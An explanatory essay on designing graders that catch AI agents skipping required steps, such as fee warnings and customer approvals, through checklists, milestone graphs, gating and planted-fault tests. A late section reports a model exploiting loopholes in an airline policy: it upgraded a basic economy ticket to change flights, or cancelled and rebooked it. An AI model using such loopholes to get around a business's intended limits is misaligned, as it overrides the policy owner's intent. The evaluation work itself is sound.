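A bad item for the airline task would be "The agent handled the cancellation responsibly". The agent in the faulty run verified the customer's identity, cancelled the right booking and reported the correct refund, so a model judge could easily answer yes. Even a no wouldn't tell the developer what was missing. A good item covers only the fee warning:

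| Part | Fee-warning item |
|---|---|
| Act | The agent tells the customer the amount of the cancellation fee |
| Trigger | The agent calls the cancellation function for a booking that carries a fee |
| Deadline | Before the customer agrees, or before the call if the customer never agrees |
| Counts as evidence | A message that states the fee, or that gives both the price paid and the refund |
| Doesn't count | "A fee may apply", or a fee that appears only in a tool result |
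| Not applicable | The customer had already shown that they knew the fee |

Each checklist item takes its trigger, deadline and excuse from the obligation and adds the evidence. *SkillCoach* (Zhu, Mao and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar template to grade how well agents follow written procedures. For each step, a language model quotes the source text that requires it, then lists the evidence that would show the agent did or skipped it and any condition that makes it unnecessary. The prompt bans steps such as "understand the task" and "follow the workflow", because no event in a run would show whether the agent had done them.

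Each item should contain only one act. "The agent warned of the fee and got a yes" has no clear answer if the agent gave the warning but never got the yes. Peng, Qi and colleagues (*Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, 2026) removed items that combined several conditions when they built a test for model judges. They also removed items that nobody could settle from the record, such as a demand for the "most up-to-date" information with no date given.

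The "not applicable" answer prevents false alarms when a step's trigger never occurs. In *Bank-World*, a set of simulated banking tasks by Rupawalla (2026), a simulated employee may change the instructions during the run, and items that depend on a new instruction count only if the employee delivered it. *Bridging Foundational and Agentic Capabilities of LLMs* (Guo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) similarly scores an omitted requirement as 0 but leaves an operation out of the average if the agent had no opportunity to perform it. A lenient judge could use "not applicable" to excuse a real omission, so Zhu and colleagues require the judge to cite the written condition that made the step unnecessary.

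### Who checks each item

Code can check the three airline items about tool calls, while the three about messages need a model judge. Checking the order of the warning and the cancellation takes both, because the judge has to find the warning before code can compare their positions.

Chong, Abichandani and colleagues (2026), in *Talk, Evaluate, Diagnose*, gave every item to a model judge instead. They converted the checks in two existing benchmarks into *grading notes*, which are plain sentences about tool calls, their order and the agent's replies. One example is "Agent should enable cellular service before sending message". They had GPT-4.1 judge each note separately several times and took the majority verdict.

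Chong and colleagues compared these verdicts with human ones in eight small samples of 27 to 42 notes. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, ranged from 0.60 to 0.94. These figures slightly overstate agreement, because cases that the human found ambiguous counted as agreement.

Grading notes are easy to read, and the same format works for any agent whose runs the developer has saved. They can also help locate a fault. An agent based on GPT-4o-mini attempted one airline task 20 times and usually met either 40% or 60% of the notes. Chong and colleagues traced the recurring failure to a note requiring the agent to cancel a particular reservation. Judging each run several times also helps identify the source of inconsistent results. The agent is inconsistent if the judge's answers differ between runs but stay the same each time a given run is judged. When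 the answers vary for a single run, the note may be unclear or the judge unreliable.

A larger test suggests that code should check tool calls where it can. Peng and colleagues had 18 models judge 843 items on long runs by coding agents. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of a judge's accuracy on met items and on unmet ones, so guessing gives 50%. GPT-5.4 did best, with 89.4%, close to the human average of 90.5%. But some models did much worse on items about tool use. Claude Sonnet 4.6, for example, scored 72.1% on those and 86.0% on items about the requested outcome.

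Rupawalla combines the two kinds of grader by linking some judged items to code checks. As in Tool-Veritas, a failed code check overrides the judge.

### Quoting the turn that satisfies the item

When a judge marks a message item as met, it should quote the message and give its position in the run. Zhu and colleagues require both, and an agent gets no credit for a step it only claims to have done. Code can then confirm that the quoted words appear at that position, that the agent sent them, and that they came before the deadline. In the faulty airline run, the only message about money that the judge could quote is the closing one about the $325 refund. If the judge mistook this for a fee warning, code would reject it because it came after the cancellation.

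When an agent skips a required step, the judge has nothing in the run to quote. *DRACO* (2026), a method for training agents with checklists, therefore uses a prompt that has the judge link the failure to the last step by which the agent should have acted. For the missing fee warning, that step is the cancellation call, so a reviewer can start there and read backwards.

Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, tested a similar rule on judges of written answers. They numbered the sentences of the source text and required the judge to cite one for each error it reported. False reports fell from 3.36 to 2.88 per error-free answer. This supports quoting in agent runs only indirectly, because the citations justified reported errors, whereas a quoted warning justifies a pass.

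### Omitted or not visible

If a warning isn't in the record, the agent may have skipped it, or it may have appeared somewhere the record doesn't cover, such as an approval screen. The grader therefore needs to be able to answer "not visible in this record" as well as "met", "omitted" and "not applicable".

The designer can settle many of these cases in advance by noting which records are complete. If the log contains every message, and the agent could only have given the warning in a message, no warning in the log means the agent omitted it. If approvals sometimes happen outside the log, the right answer for a missing approval is "not visible", and someone has to find the other record.

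Published graders handle missing evidence in different ways. The judge used by Chong and colleagues marks an item as incomplete if the log contains no relevant tool call, whatever the agent wrote. This denies credit for calls the agent only described, but it also fails agents for steps the log didn't capture. In *Grounded Checklist Partial Credit for Agent Skill Trajectories*, Qin, Yin and Wang (2026) let their judge abstain and leave abstentions out of the score.

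That choice can produce misleadingly high scores. If the judge abstained on both the warning and the yes, the faulty airline run would score 4/4 = 1.00. Qin and colleagues therefore also report coverage, the share of items that the judge could settle from the log, which here would be 4/6, or 67%. Counting every abstention as a failure widened the gap between the average scores of successful and unsuccessful runs from 0.338 to 0.445, but they rejected this change because the improvement came from treating missing evidence as evidence of failure.

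Judges may also underuse neutral answers such as "not visible". *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) reports that model judges underuse verdicts that favour neither side, even when their instructions allow such verdicts. When a judge first had to list the evidence for and against a claim, it often listed opposing evidence and then ruled as if there were none. Designers should therefore test a judge on some runs with known gaps in the log, to see whether it ever answers "not visible".

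### Averaging and gating

The simplest way to combine the items is to average them. The faulty airline run meets four of the six, so it scores

4/6 = 0.67

Weights can hide the omissions further. A designer who sees the cancellation as the main purpose of the task might give it a weight of 5 and every other item a weight of 1. The faulty run then scores

(1 + 1 + 5 + 1)/10 = 0.80

With gating, the designer marks the warning and the yes as critical, and the run scores 0. The table compares the three methods on four runs:

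| Run | Average | Weighted average | Average with gating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| No warning or yes | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0 |
| No refund message | 0.83 | 0.90 | 0.83 |
| Stops after fetching the booking | 0.67 | 0.29 | 0.67 |

The agent in the last run never cancels, so only three items apply, and it meets two of them. An agent that stopped too early gets the same plain average as one that cancelled without asking, but the second agent's weighted average is much higher.

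The main argument for partial credit is that it reveals differences between agents that rarely succeed completely. In *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026), a benchmark of difficult coding tasks, four models earned full credit on 1.0% to 3.8% of runs. With partial credit, their scores ranged from 32.2% to 40.0%, and one model was clearly ahead of the other three. *PPT-Eval* (2026), which tests agents on PowerPoint tasks, gives the example of an agent that added a requested shape to a slide but put it in the wrong place. Under one common form of gating, the agent would get no credit for adding the shape.

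Supporters of gating reply that some failures make the rest of the work worthless. *KWBench* (2026), a benchmark of professional work, gives the example of a contract review that misses the liability clause, an omission that good formatting can't make up for. In this benchmark, failing any mandatory item reduces the score to 0. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) adds that a weighted sum lets a model make up for missing the item that matters by collecting points on easy ones. The faulty airline run scores 0.67 this way.

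Gating also discards information. In Rupawalla's tests, four models made 800 attempts at banking tasks, with no further instructions after the start, and 399 attempts scored 0. In 173 of these, the agent had made the right decision but hadn't completed the required actions. In 212 it had done neither, and in 14 it had completed the actions without making the right decision. All three groups get the same score, so Rupawalla also keeps the verdict on each item.

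A gate can also give very different failures the same score. In nine of Rupawalla's other tasks, agents needed approval for particular payments, and the 41 attempts that broke this rule all scored 0. In 31 of them the agent paid without prior approval, in five it paid more than the approved amount, and in another five it paid $20.47 less than the approved amount.

Each critical item also adds a chance that the judge will fail a correct run. Suppose the judge wrongly marks 5% of completed items as missing, and these errors are independent. About 10% of correct runs would then score 0 with two critical items, and about 26% with six. This is a good reason to mark a step as critical only if the designer thinks better performance elsewhere could never make up for omitting it.

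A softer option is to cap the score. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* caps a run that lacks an essential property at a score such as 0.60, and reserves 0 for violations such as changing the project's own tests. The cap must be low enough to reduce the run's score. Zhu and colleagues use a cap of 0.7 when a critical step is missing, which would not change the faulty airline run's average of 0.67.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* groups related items and gives credit for a group only if the model satisfies every item in it. If the warning, the yes and the cancellation formed one group, the faulty run would also lose the credit for cancelling, and its score would fall from 0.80 to 0.30 with the weights above.

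Developers can check critical items separately instead of counting them in an overall quality score. *DeliverBench* (2026), which tests agents on long professional projects, does this. A developer looking for omissions can also report how often the agent missed each critical item, for example "the agent skipped the fee warning in 12 of the 100 runs that required it".

### Generating the items with a model

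Writing items by hand for hundreds of tasks is slow, so Qin and colleagues had experts write one set of rules for what a valid item looks like. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then used the rules to generate 713 items for 87 tasks, with a median of eight per task. Its input for each task included the instructions and the official tests, but no runs, results or reference solution, so it couldn't fit the items to a particular agent's actions or copy an expert's habits from a sample solution.

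Every item includes an exact quotation from the task's instructions. The model labelled each item by how a grader could verify it. Existing tests covered 82.3% of the items, new code could check another 14.9%, and the remaining 2.8% needed judgement. For all 713 items, a program confirmed that the quotation appeared in the instructions and that any test the item referred to existed. These checks can catch an invented requirement, but they can't show that the list is complete.

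GPT-5.4-mini then judged the items using the log of each run. It could accept tool outputs and file contents as evidence, but not the agent's own claims. Qin and colleagues compared the resulting scores with the same model's overall ratings of the same runs. The chance that a randomly chosen successful run scored higher than a randomly chosen unsuccessful one was 0.689 with the checklist and 0.619 with the overall rating. The confidence interval for the difference just included zero, so this is at best moderate evidence that the checklist works better.

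The comparison with human judgments was more favourable. Five annotators reviewed 96 runs from 12 tasks without seeing the scores. When they preferred one run of a task to another, the checklist scores matched their preference 73.0% of the time and the overall ratings did so 61.3% of the time. The correlation with the annotators' ratings of each run's progress was only 0.38 for the checklist scores and 0.22 for the overall ratings.

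Qin and colleagues also tested whether the verdicts depended on the evidence. They took 218 items that the judge had marked as met and replaced the decisive evidence with a plausible but wrong value. The judge changed its answer to no in 73.5% of cases and abstained in a few more, but still answered yes in more than a fifth. A designer can run the same test on message items, for example by changing "$75" to "$25" in a fee warning.

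None of these results measures how often the method catches a skipped confirmation, and the method would need two changes for the airline task. First, the model also has to be able to quote the airline's policy, because a request to cancel a booking doesn't mention a fee warning. Second, the ban on using the agent's claims as evidence has to be relaxed for messages, because a fee warning is a message from the agent. The judge should accept a message as evidence of what the agent told the customer, but not of what it did to the booking.

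### Freezing the list

LiveMCPBench, a benchmark of agents with access to many tools, has a model write new criteria for each task on every run. The grader uses human-written steps only if this fails. Vaghasiya and colleagues ran the same setup 23 times on the same 95 tasks, and the number of tasks passed ranged from 55 (57.9%) to 73 (76.8%).

The changing criteria weren't the only cause. The agent also redid every task in each run, and the judge could grade borderline cases inconsistently. Vaghasiya and colleagues didn't measure these effects separately. To separate them, a developer could save one set of runs and grade it repeatedly, first with a fixed list and then with a new list each time.

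The standard deviation of the scores was still surprisingly large, at 5.4 percentage points. It would have been about 4.7 points if every task were an independent draw with the average 69.4% chance of passing. Most benchmarks should have an even smaller spread than that, because they contain some tasks that an agent nearly always passes and others that it nearly always fails.

A designer can remove the part of the spread in scores that comes from changing criteria by freezing the list before scoring begins. Otherwise, a new list might leave out the fee warning, and the agent would appear to have stopped skipping it when it hadn't. Even with a frozen list, chance or the judge's errors can still cause a difference between two agents' scores.

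The designer can revise the first draft before freezing it. Zhu and colleagues have a model suggest revisions based on how the checklist performs on real runs, and they accept a revision only if it improves results on other runs. The model may clarify what counts as evidence or when a step is optional, but it can't change the list of steps. On 50 test tasks, the share of human-identified key points that the checklist could assess rose from 71.6% to 83.7%, as judged by Gemini 3.1 Pro.

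A designer can make similar corrections on a set of pilot runs and then freeze the checklist. If a reviewer later finds an error, such as a missing exception for customers who already know the fee, the corrected checklist should get a new version number. The developer can then regrade the saved runs with it, so that older and newer agents are graded against the same requirements.

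## Allowing for many acceptable paths

A list of required steps is fair only if the grader accepts every correct way of carrying them out, and even a small task has many. Suppose the airline customer has three bookings and wants to cancel the most expensive one. The agent has to fetch all three, in any order, which gives 3 × 2 × 1 = 6 correct sequences. Suppose the agent may also look up the baggage rules, which does no harm. The run has eight required events (the identity check, three fetches, the warning, the customer's yes, the cancellation and the refund message), so the agent can make the extra lookup at any of nine points or not at all. That gives 6 × 10 = 60 correct sequences. Allowing a second harmless lookup, such as the weather, brings the total to 654.

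Recording 654 reference runs would be impractical, but one precedence rule, that the agent must not cancel before the customer agrees, holds in all of them because it doesn't involve the fetches or lookups. To grade the whole task, a designer needs several such rules and a way to combine them into a score.

### Required events as a graph

*ToolSandbox* (Lu, Holleis and colleagues, 2024) introduced a way to allow for many acceptable paths. It is a benchmark from Apple in which agents use tools such as contacts, messages and reminders on behalf of a simulated user. For each of its 1,032 scenarios, an annotator lists the events that must happen, called *milestones*, and draws an arrow from one milestone to another if the first must happen before the second. The result is a *directed acyclic graph*, a set of points joined by arrows that never loop back. Milestones with no path of arrows between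 them can happen in either order.

In one scenario, the user wants to send a text message while the phone's cellular service is off. There are four milestones:

1. The settings database shows that cellular service is on.
2. The agent searches the contacts with the right arguments.
3. The agent calls the function that sends the message, after milestones 1 and 2.
4. The message database contains the text and the right phone number, after milestone 3.

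An agent may turn the service on before or after it searches the contacts. It may also try to send the message, get an error, turn the service on and try again. All of these runs can earn full marks.

To score a run, the grader uses snapshots of the databases and the conversation at every turn. Each milestone has a similarity function, which gives a number from 0 to 1 for how well a snapshot matches it. A phone number has to match exactly, whereas the text of a message can match loosely. The grader considers the possible ways of assigning milestones to turns, keeps those that respect every arrow, and takes the one with the highest average similarity:

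S = max over assignments *f* of (1/m) × Σ sim(milestone *i*, turn *f(i)*)

where m is the number of milestones. Extra turns don't lower S, so harmless lookups cost nothing.

The annotator can also list events that must not happen, called *minefields*. The final score is

score = S × [no forbidden event matched]

so matching any forbidden event reduces the score to 0. In one scenario, the agent has a function for calculating the time between two dates but no way of finding out the current time. Any call to that function has to contain an invented time, so the call is forbidden. GPT-4 made it and scored 0.

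A graph can still leave out a valid route that its writer didn't think of. A second annotator therefore attempted each scenario with the same information as an agent. Lu and colleagues then ran several models on the scenarios at least four times to test the graphs on correct and incorrect runs.

### The airline cancellation as a graph

For the original task with one booking, the graph has six milestones. The last column gives each one's similarity in the faulty run, assuming that the grader can recognise warnings and approvals reliably:

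| Milestone | Must come after | Faulty run |
|---|---|---|
| Identity verified | – | 1 |
| Booking fetched | Identity verified | 1 |
| Customer warned of the fee | Booking fetched | 0 |
| Customer says yes | Warning | 0 |
| Cancellation call | Yes | 1 |
| Customer told of the refund | Cancellation call | 1 |

S is 4/6 = 0.67, the same as the checklist average. The cancellation earns full credit even though the yes that should precede it never happened, because the arrows only restrict which turns the grader may choose. The grader can assign the warning and the yes to any turns between the fetch and the cancellation, give them 0, and still match the cancellation.

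If the database includes an approvals table that only the customer can write to, the designer can define the forbidden event as a snapshot in which the booking is cancelled and the table has no approval for it. The faulty run then scores 0.67 × 0 = 0. Forbidding the cancellation call itself would fail every correct run too. The forbidden snapshot should require exact matches, because any similarity above 0 sets the whole score to 0.

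Late confirmations need similar care. Suppose the agent cancels a booking, then warns of the fee, gets a yes and states the refund. If the cancellation milestone is the state "the booking is cancelled", every snapshot after the cancellation matches it, including those after the yes. The grader can therefore assign the milestones in the required order and score the run 6/6. If the milestone is the cancellation call itself, the run scores at most 5/6. ToolSandbox addresses this problem more directly with a *guardrail*, which tests whether a database changed between two milestones. A guardrail on the bookings table from the fetch to the yes would detect the early cancellation.

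Loose text matching is also risky for warnings. ToolSandbox scores message content with ROUGE-L, which is based on the longest series of words that two texts share in the same order. Suppose the milestone's text is "The cancellation fee is $75". The correct warning "This will cost you $75" shares one word out of five and scores 0.2, while the false warning "The cancellation fee is $0" shares four and scores 0.8. A model judge would suit this milestone better.

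Lu and colleagues list mandatory confirmation and authentication among the problems that ToolSandbox doesn't address, because most designs let the model decide when to confirm. They suggest enforcing confirmation in the software around the model instead.

### Graders built on the same idea

Meta's Gaia2 benchmark, which runs on a platform described in *ARE* (2025), uses a graph made up only of writes, so the agent can look things up any number of times. Annotators record the smallest set of writes that solves each task and which writes depend on others. The grader first checks that the agent used each writing tool exactly as many times as the annotators did. It then tries to match each expected write to one of the agent's, comparing identifiers exactly and using a model judge to compare free text. A match counts only if everything the write depends on has already happened.

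Messages to the user are tool calls on this platform, so a question can be part of the graph. The grader also checks each turn separately, and a turn ends when the agent reports to the user. For the airline task, the only write expected in the first turn would be a message warning of the fee and asking for approval. The faulty run would fail that turn because it also contains a cancellation. But an agent that gave the warning in one turn and asked for approval in the next would probably fail too, even though the customer would have had everything they needed before deciding.

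On 450 runs that people had labelled, this graph-based grader agreed with the labels 98% of the time. When the same language model received all the agent's actions and the criteria in one prompt, it agreed 72% of the time. Only 53% of the runs it accepted were correct, compared with 99% for the graph-based grader. These results suggest that code should handle counting and order, and that the model judge should only compare pairs of texts. However, the labels recorded the verdict the grader was supposed to give, so they don't show whether the graphs contained every step a user would want.

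Ignoring lookups can also hide missing actions. If the airline agent verifies identity by looking up the customer's details, that check is a read, so a grader that examines only writes won't detect when the agent skips it. *SABER* (2025) found that, in τ-bench runs by three models, each additional deviation in the writes reduced the odds of success by 55% to 92% on airline tasks and by 87% to 96% on retail tasks. This is weak evidence for examining only writes, because τ-bench defines success mainly by the final database, which only writes can change. A strong link was therefore almost inevitable, and it doesn't show that skipping an identity check is harmless.

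*From Evidence to Action* (2026) describes a benchmark that requires the run to contain relevant information about the item in question before the agent makes a consequential call. An agent that fetched booking A and then cancelled booking B would fail, even though a fetch came before the cancellation. Code can check this requirement from the run without constraining any other lookups.

Simpler tools still use a single sequence. *AgentTrustCI* (2026), a testing framework for agents written in Java, has a relaxed mode that allows extra calls but requires the expected tools in a fixed order. If a task needs a weather lookup and a baggage lookup, an agent that makes both but not in the expected order fails. The framework compares only tool names, so an agent that fetched the same booking three times would pass a test meant to require fetching three different bookings.

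### Drawing the graph automatically

Writing milestones by hand is slow, so *DynSTEER* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to draft them. The target is six candidate graphs per task. A program discards invalid graphs and keeps each milestone that appears in more than half of the valid ones. Compared with ToolSandbox's expert graphs, the merged graphs contained 81.9% of the required tool operations and 75.3% of the forbidden events. A grader that relied on them would therefore lack about a quarter of the prohibitions.

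The design of the drafts is a bigger problem for confirmations. Every milestone has to name a function from the tool catalogue, so an ordinary message to the customer can't be one. The model also drafts the graph from only the user's request, the tools and the starting state, which don't include an airline's written policy. A designer would have to add the policy to these inputs and record warnings and approvals as tool calls.

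DynSTEER enforces order more strictly than ToolSandbox. An action can complete a milestone only if every milestone before it is already complete. With the six-part airline graph, the faulty run would complete the first two milestones and then stop making progress, since neither the cancellation nor the refund message could count without the yes. This makes the gap easy to locate. However, if the judge failed to recognise the warning in a correct run, that single mistaken "no" would stop the run's progress at the same point.

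Experiments can also show which steps depend on others. *From Reasoning Strings to Partial Orders* (2026) describes a method that swaps two neighbouring steps in a reasoning task, such as a computer-checked proof, and replays the result. If both orders work and lead to equivalent states, the order doesn't matter. If only one order works, the method records a dependency.

This would work well for the three fetches, and for a function that can't run until another has finished. But it could miss the most important arrow in the airline task, the one from the user's yes to the cancellation. The cancellation function doesn't check for a yes, so moving the yes after the cancellation produces no error and leaves the same final database. A replay that tests only for errors and differences in state would therefore allow either order. That arrow comes from the policy, and somebody has to write it into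 the reference.

### Omissions that alternatives let through

A graph allows steps in different orders, but some correct runs contain different steps. An agent might find a booking by email address instead of by number, or rely on an approval the customer stored in their profile. Designers add these alternatives to the reference to avoid false alarms. Adding an alternative can only make a grader accept more runs, so false alarms and recall each fall or stay the same.

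The grader in the earlier example flagged 15 of 20 runs with a missing confirmation and 8 of 80 runs with no errors. If accepting a stored approval removes six of the false alarms and three of the correct flags, the false-alarm rate falls from 10% to 2.5% (2/80) and recall falls from 75% to 60% (12/20). Whether that is a good trade depends on how much harm an unapproved cancellation does.

The kinds of alternative let different omissions through:

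| Change to the reference | Correct run it rescues | Omission it can hide |
|---|---|---|
| Several reference runs | The agent finds the booking by email address | The agent copies a run in which the customer had already accepted the fee |
| Equivalent actions | The agent relies on an approval in the customer's profile | The agent opens the profile, which contains no approval |
| Conditional item | The ticket has no cancellation fee | The agent never fetches the booking, so no fee appears in the run |
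| Condition on the state | The agent cancels by an unexpected route | The agent cancels without asking |

*Scaling the Horizon, Not the Parameters* (2026) describes an efficient way to produce several reference runs for training. A system generates several runs for the same goal, with different tools, actions or clarifying questions, and keeps those that a verifier accepts. This collects routes that no single expert would think of. But if the verifier checks only the end state, a run that skipped the confirmation can become a reference, and any later run with the same omission can then pass. A designer should screen the runs for required steps before using them as references.

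The grader also has to choose the right reference. If it compares the agent's run with every reference and keeps the best match, the faulty run passes, as with the excused expert run. It is safer to select the references by what the customer said and what the database contained, and only then compare the agent's actions with them.

*Equivalent actions.* A stored approval can replace asking the customer, but a profile lookup only shows whether one exists. Support agents open the profile in many runs anyway, often to verify identity, so almost every run will pass if the grader accepts any lookup in place of the customer's yes. The checklist item should require that the lookup came before the cancellation and returned an approval that covers this booking at a fee of at least $75.

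Meta's platform avoids the problem by rejecting equivalent writes. If the annotators used the Chats app and the agent sends the same text through Messages, the run fails. This keeps the grader strict, but task writers have to state the user's preferences clearly enough that only one set of writes is correct. The approach is reasonable for a benchmark but less so for conversations with real customers.

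Some checklist items are conditional. The fee warning, for example, applies only if the ticket carries a fee, so the grader has to find out whether it does. If the grader reads the fee from the tool results in the run, an agent that cancels without fetching the booking never triggers the item, and the missing warning goes undetected. The grader can avoid this by reading the fee from the database as it stood just before the cancellation.

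*Conditions on the state* are the most tolerant, since they accept any route to the right result. For example, the agent can meet ToolSandbox's milestone for cellular service no matter how it turns the service on. A condition on the state can check for a confirmation only if there is a record of it, such as the approvals table.

### The advice against fixed sequences

Anthropic and Google both advise against grading every step. Anthropic considers checking for a particular sequence of tool calls too rigid, because agents regularly find valid approaches that the designers didn't expect. It says that it is often better to "grade what the agent produced, not the path it took". *The Anatomy of Harness Engineering*, by Mullen and Gunderman (2026) at Google, recommends outcome-based checks for complex tasks, for instance with a model judge, and warns against enforcing a rigid tool sequence. For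 simple tasks with one best solution, it suggests a strict check that the agent reached a particular milestone.

The advice is sound for steps that an agent chooses for its own convenience. Fetching the bookings in reverse order, for example, harms no one. Asking for confirmation is different because the airline's policy requires it and it lets the customer decide, so cancelling without asking isn't another path to the same result.

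Both companies' own examples still include required steps. Anthropic's sample refund grader requires calls that verify the customer's identity and send a confirmation, but in any order. Mullen and Gunderman want tests of whether an agent asks a clarifying question when the request is vague, and whether it runs a validator before declaring a changed build file complete. The second test is a precedence rule. Their sample code tests only whether the agent makes a web search call at some point when the user asks about the weather, and allows any other tool calls before or after it.

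So the advice is compatible with the case for checking confirmations. A designer can list the steps that the policy or the user's interests require, along with the few constraints on their order, and leave everything else open. The difficult cases are those where the agent's unexpected route raises doubts about what the policy requires.

### The booking that Claude Opus 4.5 changed

One such case comes from τ²-bench. A customer with a basic economy ticket wants to fly two days later. The airline's policy doesn't allow changes to basic economy flights, so the benchmark expects the agent to refuse. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5* reports that the model found a way to make the change within the policy, which lets customers change cabin on any reservation and change flights in other classes. The agent could upgrade the ticket first and then change the flights. The customer would pay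 more but could travel on the new date. The benchmark scored the run as a failure.

Anthropic's accounts of this behaviour differ in tone. The announcement calls the route legitimate and an example of creative problem solving, but adds that clever ways around intended constraints could count as gaming the rules in other contexts. The article on evaluations calls the route a better solution for the user. The model's system card is more cautious and describes a gap between the letter and the spirit of the instructions. It also reports a second loophole, in which the model cancelled the reservation and made a new one for the dates the customer wanted, reasoning that this wasn't a modification.

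There is a good argument for passing the upgrade. Each step follows a written rule, the customer gets what they asked for, and the airline receives the higher fare. In AFAR's *United Airlines Is Changing Its Cancellation Policy Again*, a United spokesperson says that customers can do the same thing by paying to upgrade from basic economy to a standard ticket and then rescheduling.

 

The argument for failing the run is that an airline that bans changes to its cheapest tickets probably means to ban them however they are made. The system card notes that the model could also downgrade the ticket afterwards, leaving the customer with a changed basic economy booking, which the ban was meant to prevent. Most businesses would worry about an agent that treats every gap in a policy as permission, even if it meant well. Only the airline could confirm which reading is right, and the benchmark's airline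 is fictional, so the question can't be settled.

The answer key affected comparisons between models as well. Anthropic corrected the airline tasks for several problems, including the loopholes:

| Model | Original tasks | Corrected tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 70.1% | 87.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 70.0% | 77.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 63.0% | 77.9% |

The two newer models scored almost the same on the original tasks but more than ten points apart after the corrections. Anthropic has an interest in corrections that favour its newest model, and the totals don't show how much of the change came from the loopholes. Anthropic sent the fixes to the benchmark's developers, and advises against using the original airline section to compare models or to measure how well they follow policy. For the original τ-bench, Princeton HAL instead offers a subset of 26 airline tasks that leaves out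 those with known problems. Removing a disputed task prevents false alarms, but the benchmark then no longer tests for omissions that only that task would have revealed.

A grader can decide part of the loophole case without the airline's ruling. The policy requires confirmation for both the upgrade and the new flights, though one clear yes that included the price could cover both. If the agent upgraded the ticket without asking, it skipped a required step, whether or not the route was legitimate. A precedence rule that requires confirmation before any write detects this omission even on a path that nobody foresaw. A reference run that ends in a refusal can't detect it, because it contains no upgrade to compare with the agent's.

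When a run takes a route the reference doesn't cover, the grader needs a verdict other than pass or fail, such as "unexpected route, needs a ruling". The run then goes to whoever owns the policy. If they accept the route, the designer adds it to the reference with its own required steps. If they reject it, the designer should change both the reference and the policy the agent reads. Anthropic found that the behaviour disappeared when the policy stated that it aimed to prevent any path to a modification. Runs made under the old wording shouldn't count as violations of the new one.

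The reference also needs a forbidden event that matches the owner's intention. Forbidding a flight change while the ticket is in basic economy would miss cases where the agent upgrades the ticket first. A condition on the state works better, for example that a reservation in basic economy at the start of the run must not have different flights at the end. To cover the second loophole, the check also has to flag runs where a basic economy booking is cancelled and a new one is made for the same passenger and route. This could flag a run where the customer was entitled to cancel and then bought another ticket, so a person should review these runs before they count as failures.

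## Testing whether the grader catches omissions

A designer who has finished a reference still doesn't know how many skipped confirmations the grader will find. One way to find out is to remove a required action from each of several correct runs and see whether the grader flags the results. Nobody has to label these runs, because the designer knows what is missing.

Software engineers call a similar approach *mutation testing*. They plant small errors in a working program and count how many the program's tests catch. *Discriminating Fixture Coverage in Agent-Infrastructure Verification Suites* (2026) notes that earlier research found that catching planted errors correlates with catching real ones. That research concerned ordinary software, so the correlation may be weaker for agents.

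### Deleting a tool call

For a required tool call, the test has five steps:

1. Choose a correct run and one required call in it.
2. Remove the call and its result.
3. Replay the remaining calls on a fresh copy of the environment, so that every later result is one the system would really return.
4. Check that nothing else in the run meets the requirement.
5. Grade the faulty and correct versions separately.

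Deleting a step carelessly introduces other errors into the run. If the designer removes the booking lookup from the airline run, the agent still warns of a $75 fee that it never looked up. A judge might flag the run for inventing a number, and the test would wrongly count that as catching the missing lookup. Mohammadi had to solve this problem for refunds, because the eligibility check also gives the agent the refund amount. When the test program deletes the check, it changes the refund to the order total, which the agent has already seen, so skipping the check is the only rule violation in the run.

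A deletion can also fail to create an omission because a duplicate remains. When Fox and colleagues tried to remove every trace of a fact from clinical notes, only 71 of 126 attempts passed review. Most of the others failed because the fact survived elsewhere or the note no longer read naturally. An airline agent might likewise mention the fee twice. In *Evidence-First Agentic Verification*, Sanayei, Dumitru and colleagues (2026) delete a call only if no other successful call has the same name and arguments.

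### Deleting a message that the customer answered

If the designer deletes only the agent's question from the airline run, the customer's "yes, go ahead" remains with no question before it. A judge might flag the run because the conversation is odd, or pass it because it contains a yes. So the designer also has to delete the reply and any later reference to it, such as "as you agreed". If the question also mentioned the $75, deleting the separate fee warning would not create an omission.

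The customer's later behaviour may also have to change. A customer who hears about the fee only after the cancellation might complain, so it is unrealistic for every customer to say thank you. The more natural method is to keep the run up to the point of the omission, instruct the agent to cancel without asking, and let the simulated customer respond.

*CompliBench* (Yang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar method to create 318 customer-service conversations. It alters some of the agent's guidelines, for example by leaving out a required action, and then simulates the whole conversation. An altered guideline must change what the agent visibly writes, and the agent must be unable to follow both it and the original. Several models then check that each reply obeys the guideline it was based on.

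The drawback is that the faulty conversation may differ from a correct one in many other ways. A designer can reduce this problem by simulating several correct and several faulty continuations from the same point or, as Feng and colleagues did, by pairing natural runs of the same task.

GPT-5 flagged 78% to 84% of the altered turns in CompliBench, depending on the industry, and Gemini 3 Pro flagged 91% to 95%. Only some of the alterations were omissions. The test is harder than ordinary grading because Yang and colleagues searched for alterations that a model judge had missed. They reviewed 117 of GPT-5's misses in healthcare conversations and found that it had overlooked key evidence in 31, such as the agent's failure to request a document.

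### Paired discrimination

Recall on its own would reward a grader that flags every run. *Paired discrimination*, written Δ, subtracts the flags that the grader would have raised anyway:

Δ = (flag rate on faulty runs) − (flag rate on the correct runs they were made from)

It can also be computed from the pairs on which the two verdicts differ:

Δ = (b₁₀ − b₀₁) / n

where b₁₀ is the number of pairs in which the grader flags only the faulty version, b₀₁ is the number in which it flags only the correct version, and n is the total number of pairs. Here are invented results for three graders on 20 pairs of airline runs:

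| Grader | Flags only the faulty run | Flags only the correct run | Flags both | Flags neither | Recall | False alarms | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reads only the last message | 0 | 0 | 7 | 13 | 35% | 35% | 0 |
| Flags everything | 0 | 0 | 20 | 0 | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| Uses a checklist | 15 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 80% | 10% | 0.70 |

Only the checklist grader can tell the two versions apart. The designer should still report recall and false alarms alongside Δ, because a grader with 70% recall and no false alarms would also have a Δ of 0.70 but would be much less work to use.

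Some tests show a judge a complete run and a version with something missing, then ask which is better. *BabelJudge* (2026) does this with runs that lack an intermediate step or stop halfway. This is probably easier than real grading, where the judge sees only one run.

### Planted faults at a support desk

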